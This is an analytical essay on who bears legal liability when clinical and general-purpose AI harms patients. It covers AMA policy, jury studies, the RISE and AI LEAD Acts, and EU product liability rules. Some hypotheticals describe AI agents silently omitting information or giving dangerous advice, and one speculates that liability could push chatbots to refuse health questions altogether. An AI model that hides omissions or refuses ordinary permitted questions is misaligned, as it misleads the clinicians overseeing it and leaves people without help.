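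Two weeks before it released the liability framework, the AMA released a framework for governing agentic AI (Gleeson, 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*). Agentic systems carry out a series of steps toward a goal with little supervision. According to Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, the liability framework builds on the AMA's recent guidance on how organizations should use and govern clinical AI.

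AI agents fit poorly into the division between assistive and autonomous AI. An agent might search a patient's record, decide which results matter, order a test and draft a referral for the physician to sign. Her signature makes the AI look assistive, but the agent chose what to leave out of the referral, and she may never learn of it. It would make more sense to ask who could have caught the error at each step than to classify the whole system by its last step.

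### The call for legislation

In November the AMA asked for federal and state legislation to protect physicians from liability when AI products that they used as intended injure patients, Bettelheim reports. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product.

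Parts of the November proposals, as Bettelheim describes them, are broader than the earlier policies because they lack two limits. In 2019 the AMA demanded insurance only from developers of autonomous systems, and its rule on mandates applied only if the mandate prevented someone from reducing the risk.

The test for protecting physicians has also changed. In 2024 it was whether the physician knew, or had reason to know, of concerns about a tool, while "used as intended" depends on whether she followed the instructions. A physician who had read that a program misses small tumors, but still used it exactly as labeled, could fail the 2024 test and pass the newer one. The difference matters even more for the radiologist in the lung cancer case, who used the program as intended and then read the scan badly. A statute that covered only the program's errors would leave her liable, but a loosely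 drafted one might protect her from liability for her own mistake.

### Whom jurors blame

Experiments give some idea of what physicians risk under the present rules. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, reports an early one with a representative sample of 2,000 U.S. adults. Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or unusual care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

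Participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, participants were not similarly lenient toward physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care. These results are more favorable to AI-guided medicine than the 2019 analysis by Price, Gerke and Cohen would suggest, because lay people seemed to give some weight to the AI's advice as well as to customary practice.

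In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to judge a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56.3% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. That fell to 50.0% when the AI had also missed the bleed, though the difference was not statistically significant, and rose to 72.9% when the AI had found it. In the cancer case, 63.5% sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the tumor and 78.7% when the AI had found it.

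So a radiologist who wrongly overrides a program is in a worse legal position than one who never had the program. This is a problem for the AMA's critics. If physicians are kept in charge because they will sometimes disagree with the machine, punishing mistaken disagreement so heavily gives them a reason to defer to the machine. Overcalling also harms patients through unnecessary scans, biopsies and worry.

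Telling participants how often the program's alarms were false helped the radiologist. Support for the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% in the brain bleed case, and by much less in the cancer case. This gives physicians a reason besides safety to want the performance data that the AMA asks developers to disclose.

The way a radiologist works with the program also seems to affect whether people side with the patient. In a follow-up published in 2026, Bernstein and colleagues described to participants a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. About three quarters sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result available, compared with about half if she had read it both before and after seeing the result.

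Participants in these studies judged short written cases without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating. They judged only the physician and did not divide the blame among a physician, a hospital and a developer. The studies support the AMA's view that AI can increase a physician's exposure to liability, but they cannot show whether jurors would rather hold the developer liable.

### Lawsuits so far

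In a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha searched court decisions on injuries involving software and found little about modern AI, so they had to reason largely from cases about older kinds of software. Published decisions also give an incomplete picture, since most malpractice claims are settled or dropped before a court writes an opinion.

A wrongful death case in Alabama from 2023, over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, did reach the state supreme court. The software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim. This is a single decision under one state's law, and the tool was not a modern generative system. Still, it shows how the AMA's two positions can conflict. The association says the physician must make the final decision because patients are safer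 that way, but a developer can put the same statement in a contract and use it as a defense.

However, Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. "You can't just hold the end user responsible," he said. He was speaking about AI in general, and medicine is unusual because a licensed professional often stands between the product and the person it harms.

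### Physicians' interests and patients' interests

The AMA has an obvious stake in how liability is assigned. Fierce Healthcare notes that the association has lobbied against new physician liability for AI, and it has campaigned for decades for limits on malpractice damages. Bettelheim's headline called its latest aim a "liability shield". The AMA is open about this motive in *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, where it says its policies since 2018 have sought to "mitigate risks to patients and liability concerns for physicians".

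Hospitals and device makers have stakes too. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI, Bettelheim reports, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The AMA's stake doesn't make its argument wrong, and a fairer test is whether it applies its own principle when the result is bad for physicians. It does so in part, since it leaves physicians liable for careless selection and use of AI. But it applies the principle less well when it opposes the duty to make reasonable efforts against discriminatory algorithms, because a physician who owns a practice is sometimes the person who can stop using one.

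The AMA's case that patients benefit rests mostly on incentives and trust. A developer that pays for a defect has a reason to correct it for every patient, whereas a lawsuit against one physician may not change the software. In comments on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA also argued that dividing liability appropriately would build trust among patients and physicians and increase adoption. The first argument is stronger, because adoption benefits patients only if the tools are good.

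Moving a claim to the developer could increase the damages a patient recovers. California caps damages for pain and suffering in malpractice suits against health care providers, but the cap does not protect a software company sued over a defective product. A developer may also be able to pay more than a physician's insurance would cover. The AMA's support for caps and its support for developer liability therefore have opposite effects on the damages patients can recover.

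If the radiologist read the scan carelessly, the woman with lung cancer would keep her malpractice claim under the AMA's existing policies. If the radiologist was careful and a defect in the program caused the harm, she would need a product liability claim and would have to pay to prove a defect in software she cannot inspect. Her position would be worst if the program had FDA premarket approval, because federal law would probably block her design claim, and the proposed protection could block her claim against a physician who had used the program as intended. She could then sue only the hospital, if it had required the program or acted negligently, or the developer, if she could prove it had broken a federal rule.

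Under present law, the patient could at least try to show that the physician should have known better. According to Bettelheim, the AMA wants manufacturers, vendors and perhaps health systems to bear responsibility "instead of" physicians facing malpractice claims. Its proposal would therefore remove the physician as a defendant without guaranteeing that the patient could sue anyone else. Mandatory insurance would help only if the developer were liable. A legislature could avoid this gap by protecting the physician only when the patient has a viable claim against an insured developer or health system.

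## 2025 and 2026: the rule in the wider debate on AI product liability

In 2025, U.S. senators introduced two bills on who should be liable when AI causes harm. One would shield developers from lawsuits over tools that professionals use, and the other would make it easier to sue developers. The AMA's 2019 and 2024 policies predate both bills, and Bettelheim mentions neither in describing the laws the AMA called for in November 2026. The bills' terms are therefore the best guide to how well they fit the AMA's rule.

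### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act* in June 2025. It would make AI developers immune from civil liability for their products' errors when a "learned professional", such as a physician, uses the product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish the instructions that shape the system's behavior and a model card covering its training data, performance and limitations. They would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) calls it the first stand-alone bill to pair a conditional liability shield with a transparency mandate.

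Reckless developers would get no immunity, and patients could still sue for fraud. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a material new failure. A developer that missed the deadline would lose immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused.

The RISE Act and the AMA both start from the fact that a trained professional stands between the tool and the patient. Senator Lummis sees this as a reason to protect the developer, because the professional can check the output and has a duty to do so. Her office wrote in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals must "verify the system's outputs, and stand behind the advice they deliver". The AMA stresses that the physician depends on the developer for information and cannot repair the product. Both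 want disclosure, but under the RISE Act disclosure moves the risk to the professional, while under the AMA's rule the developer remains liable for defects it could have prevented.

The bill also goes well beyond the learned intermediary doctrine because it would block design claims as well as warning claims. A developer that accurately described a flaw could leave it in place. In the earlier scan-reading example, the developer would not need to pay for the $2 million fix to avoid liability, although its customers might demand the fix.

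There is still a reasonable argument for the bill. A public model card helps every buyer, including small practices that could never negotiate for one, and the federal model card requirement for health record software is about to end. The developer of a general-purpose model may also know much less than a physician about how physicians will use it.

In June 2026 the AMA asked for laws requiring physicians to direct the use of autonomous tools. This complicates its position on liability. If directing a tool counts as using it, a developer could claim immunity under the RISE Act for autonomous tools, whose developers the AMA most wants to hold liable.

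The bill has made little progress. It was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act, or AI LEAD Act, on September 29, 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes Hawley asking why AI companies should be treated differently from the maker of a defective toy car, whom parents can sue.

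A claimant could win by proving careless design, careless warnings, a broken express promise, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect, even if it had taken "all possible care". For a design claim, the patient would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, as many states already require. But a court could infer a defect when the injury is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, which would help patients who cannot inspect how a neural network works.

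Under the bill, a deployer such as a hospital would not be liable as a developer merely for using a program as its developer intended. It would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the program, or intentionally misused it and the misuse caused the harm. The AMA's November proposal to protect physicians who use products as intended has a similar aim. Unlike the AMA's proposals, the bill has no rule about mandates.

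Physicians would have more reason to worry about the bill's provision for developers who cannot pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The definition of a deployer covers anyone who uses an AI system commercially, and the AMA (2024) notes that physicians can be developers, deployers or end users. A small practice could therefore have to pay for a bankrupt vendor's mistake, and its right to seek reimbursement from the vendor would be worth little. The mandatory insurance that the AMA demands would reduce this risk, but the bill does not require it. The provision does fill a gap in the AMA's proposals, however, by giving the patient someone else to sue.

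The AI LEAD Act would also void contract terms that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability. This partly serves the aim of the AMA's October framework, which, as Bruce reported, targets vendors' indemnification clauses. But a developer could argue that an indemnification clause shifts the cost of a judgment without limiting liability. It is also unclear whether the bill would void a term like the one in the Alabama heart-screening case, which left final decisions to doctors.

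In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced. Both Senate bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. A House Democrat also circulated draft legislation in October to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Software as a product in American courts

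Without a statute, a patient may have to persuade a court that software is a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts follow, defines a product as tangible personal property. The definition also covers other things that people distribute and use in a similar way.

In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm New Jersey used to assess defendants before trial was not a product under that state's law, because nobody distributed it commercially and because it supplied information and recommendations. A company that sells a tumor-marking program does distribute it commercially, so only the point about information and recommendations might help its defense.

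A federal judge in Florida was more receptive in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas or expression in it. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and it does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

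The distinction between design and expression could matter a lot in medicine. A program that fails to mark a tumor has failed at the task it was sold to do. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose does harm through what it says, which makes it look more like a book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom guide whose readers had become critically ill after relying on it. But the court suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product.

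### The European directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is supplied outside a commercial activity.

A manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of fault. Courts can order it to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it does not comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a defect or causal link can also be presumed once the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict that defense.

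The directive addresses the professional who stands between the manufacturer and the patient more directly than American law does. A manufacturer's liability to the patient is not reduced even if someone else also contributed to the harm. If both the program and the radiologist missed the tumor, the patient could recover in full from the manufacturer, which might then seek a contribution from the radiologist under national law.

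The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. The EU has therefore strengthened claims against manufacturers while leaving malpractice claims to national law. This matches much of what the AMA wants from developers but gives physicians no new protection.

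### The missed cancer under each set of rules

Suppose that the program missed the woman's lung tumor because its developer had trained it on too few small tumors, and that the developer had accurately published the program's miss rate.

| Rules | If the radiologist was careless | If the radiologist was careful |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Malpractice claim; developer immune if it met the conditions | No claim against that developer; perhaps one against a negligent hospital |
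| AI LEAD Act | Malpractice claim, and a federal claim if the defect also caused harm | Federal claim against the developer |
| AMA's policies | Radiologist answers for the reading, developer for harm it was best placed to prevent | Developer probably liable |
| EU directive | National malpractice claim, and a no-fault claim if the defect also caused harm | No-fault claim against the manufacturer |

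The published miss rate helps the developer much more than the patient. A radiologist can learn from it that the program misses some small tumors, but not whether it has missed one in this scan. Publishing the rate still helps the developer secure immunity under the RISE Act. Under the AI LEAD Act, it would weaken the patient's failure-to-warn claim but not the design-defect claim, for which the patient would still have to prove causation.

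The AI LEAD Act might also help her if the program had premarket approval. *Riegel* concerned state requirements, whereas the Act would create a federal claim. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), the Supreme Court allowed a federal false-advertising suit over a juice label even though the FDA regulated such labels. A developer could not simply rely on *Riegel*, though it could argue that medical devices are different.

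If the radiologist and the developer were both at fault, the AMA's policies give no formula for dividing the damages. The AI LEAD Act's section on shared fault covers only developers and deployers, and its wording is confusing. It makes each "jointly and severally liable" for its own portion of the harm, when that phrase normally means that either party may have to pay for all of it.

### Federal override of state law

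Malpractice and product liability are mostly state law, so a federal override could change all of this. In 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, but the Senate left the moratorium out of its version, according to Tyroch. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order cannot itself repeal them.

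Members of Congress have continued to propose national rules for AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that in July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards on transparency, audits and catastrophic risk for the most advanced models. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

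Whether a federal law overriding state AI statutes would also block ordinary lawsuits over defective products would depend on its wording. Under the reasoning in *Riegel*, a law that overrode state "requirements" for AI could also block patients' ordinary claims unless Congress expressly preserved them.

A broad federal override of state laws could also hurt the AMA. It has made physician liability one of its priorities in state legislatures, and Congress could block state laws that protect physicians along with those that burden developers.

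### Prescribing without a physician

Autonomous prescribing tests the AMA's rule because a patient may take a drug without a clinician reviewing the decision to prescribe it. When Doctronic's pilot began in Utah in January 2026, it covered renewals of about 190 common medications and excluded pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication before the system could act alone.

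Suppose an autonomous AI system renews a prescription for a man whose kidneys have deteriorated since his last blood test, making the drug dangerous for him. He may not know about the change. The developer decided whether the system should require a recent test, so the best-positioned rule strongly favors holding the developer liable. The AMA's clause on autonomous AI fits less well because it covers "system failure or misdiagnosis", and a system that followed its own rules using an old test result has arguably neither failed nor misdiagnosed him.

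Doctronic's malpractice insurance shows that at least one insurer will cover a narrow autonomous task. But insurance pays only up to the policy's limit. The man would also still need a legal theory, either that the system was a defective product or that the company fell below a standard of care for prescribing.

A bill in the House, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the system. The bill doesn't assign liability. If the system had premarket approval, federal law could block the patient's design claim, and there would be no prescribing physician to sue. Courts would also have to decide whether a drug maker could satisfy the learned intermediary doctrine by warning an AI prescriber.

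The RISE Act would give developers an odd incentive. A developer whose system prescribed alone would have no immunity, since no professional would be using it, but the developer might gain immunity by adding a physician who quickly approved each prescription, without making patients much safer.

The AMA has mainly responded by resisting autonomous practice. Tyroch's resolution proposed model legislation to stop AI from serving as a "prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician". Such a ban might prevent some injuries, but it would not compensate a patient hurt in a pilot that a state had already allowed.

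### General-purpose AI

The AMA's argument about who is likely to know an AI system's flaws is the part of its reasoning that extends most easily beyond medicine. A company that trains a general-purpose model can test it at scale and collect reports of failures from millions of users. An engineer or a lawyer who uses the model sees only a few of its answers. In "Negligence and AI's Human Users" (2020), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued that negligence law works poorly for people who rely on AI because they often cannot foresee its particular errors.

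Catherine Sharkey, a tort scholar, makes a related case for suing developers in "A Products Liability Framework for AI" (2024). Using medical products as her model, she argues that lawsuits can bring out information about risks that regulators missed before a product reached the market. Such information is especially useful for systems that change after release. Her argument also suggests that the RISE Act, by limiting lawsuits, would lose information that its disclosure rules would not fully replace, since a developer can publish only the failures it has looked for or heard about.

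In a 2025 proposal, the policy analyst Dean Ball suggested that private bodies, under government oversight, certify developers of advanced AI. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse. Like the RISE Act, the proposal offers developers immunity in exchange for meeting an obligation, but it would have outside experts check their practices. The argument for this protection is strongest when a customer deliberately misuses a model, and weaker when a patient asks an ordinary question and gets a dangerous answer.

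When consumers use chatbots directly, no clinician checks the advice. In its 2024 policy, the AMA asks only that clinicians be ready to counsel patients about the limits of AI-driven medical advice, which doesn't help someone who never consults one. The lack of a clinician strengthens the case for developer liability in one respect, because nobody else has the expertise to catch an error. But the developer may not know that the user has left out an important symptom, and heavy liability might lead it to refuse health questions altogether, which would hurt people who have no doctor to ask.

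Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make it harder to say who is best placed to prevent harm. For example, a hospital might retrain one to summarize patients' records, and the new version might start leaving out drug allergies. The developer knows the base model's weaknesses, but the hospital knows what it changed, and only the hospital can withdraw the altered copy. The best-positioned rule would probably put most of the liability on the hospital. Bettelheim reports that Martin Hilbert, the University of California professor, also considers it one of the main difficulties that several builders share responsibility.

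The AI LEAD Act protects the original developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but a change counts only if the developer had not authorized or reasonably anticipated it. A developer who releases a model for others to modify has authorized many changes, so it could still face claims over versions it has never seen and cannot correct.

Insurance is the other part of the AMA's approach that may not extend far beyond medicine. Insurers can cover physicians because most of their mistakes are independent of one another, whereas one flaw in a widely used model can injure many people at once. If ten million people used a chatbot and one in 100,000 suffered a $400,000 injury, the losses would total $40 million. A large company could pay that, but it might bankrupt a small one, and the losses from a model that helped cause a pandemic would exceed the limits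 of any ordinary policy.

In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil addresses the problem that no court could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. He proposes letting courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the developer's conduct also created a risk of uninsurable harm, so that developers would pay for some of the danger in advance. However, a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had not happened, and two juries could reach very different figures. Congress took another approach with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance and limits their total liability. A similar scheme for AI would guarantee victims some money, but a limit on liability would weaken developers' incentive to prevent the worst accidents.
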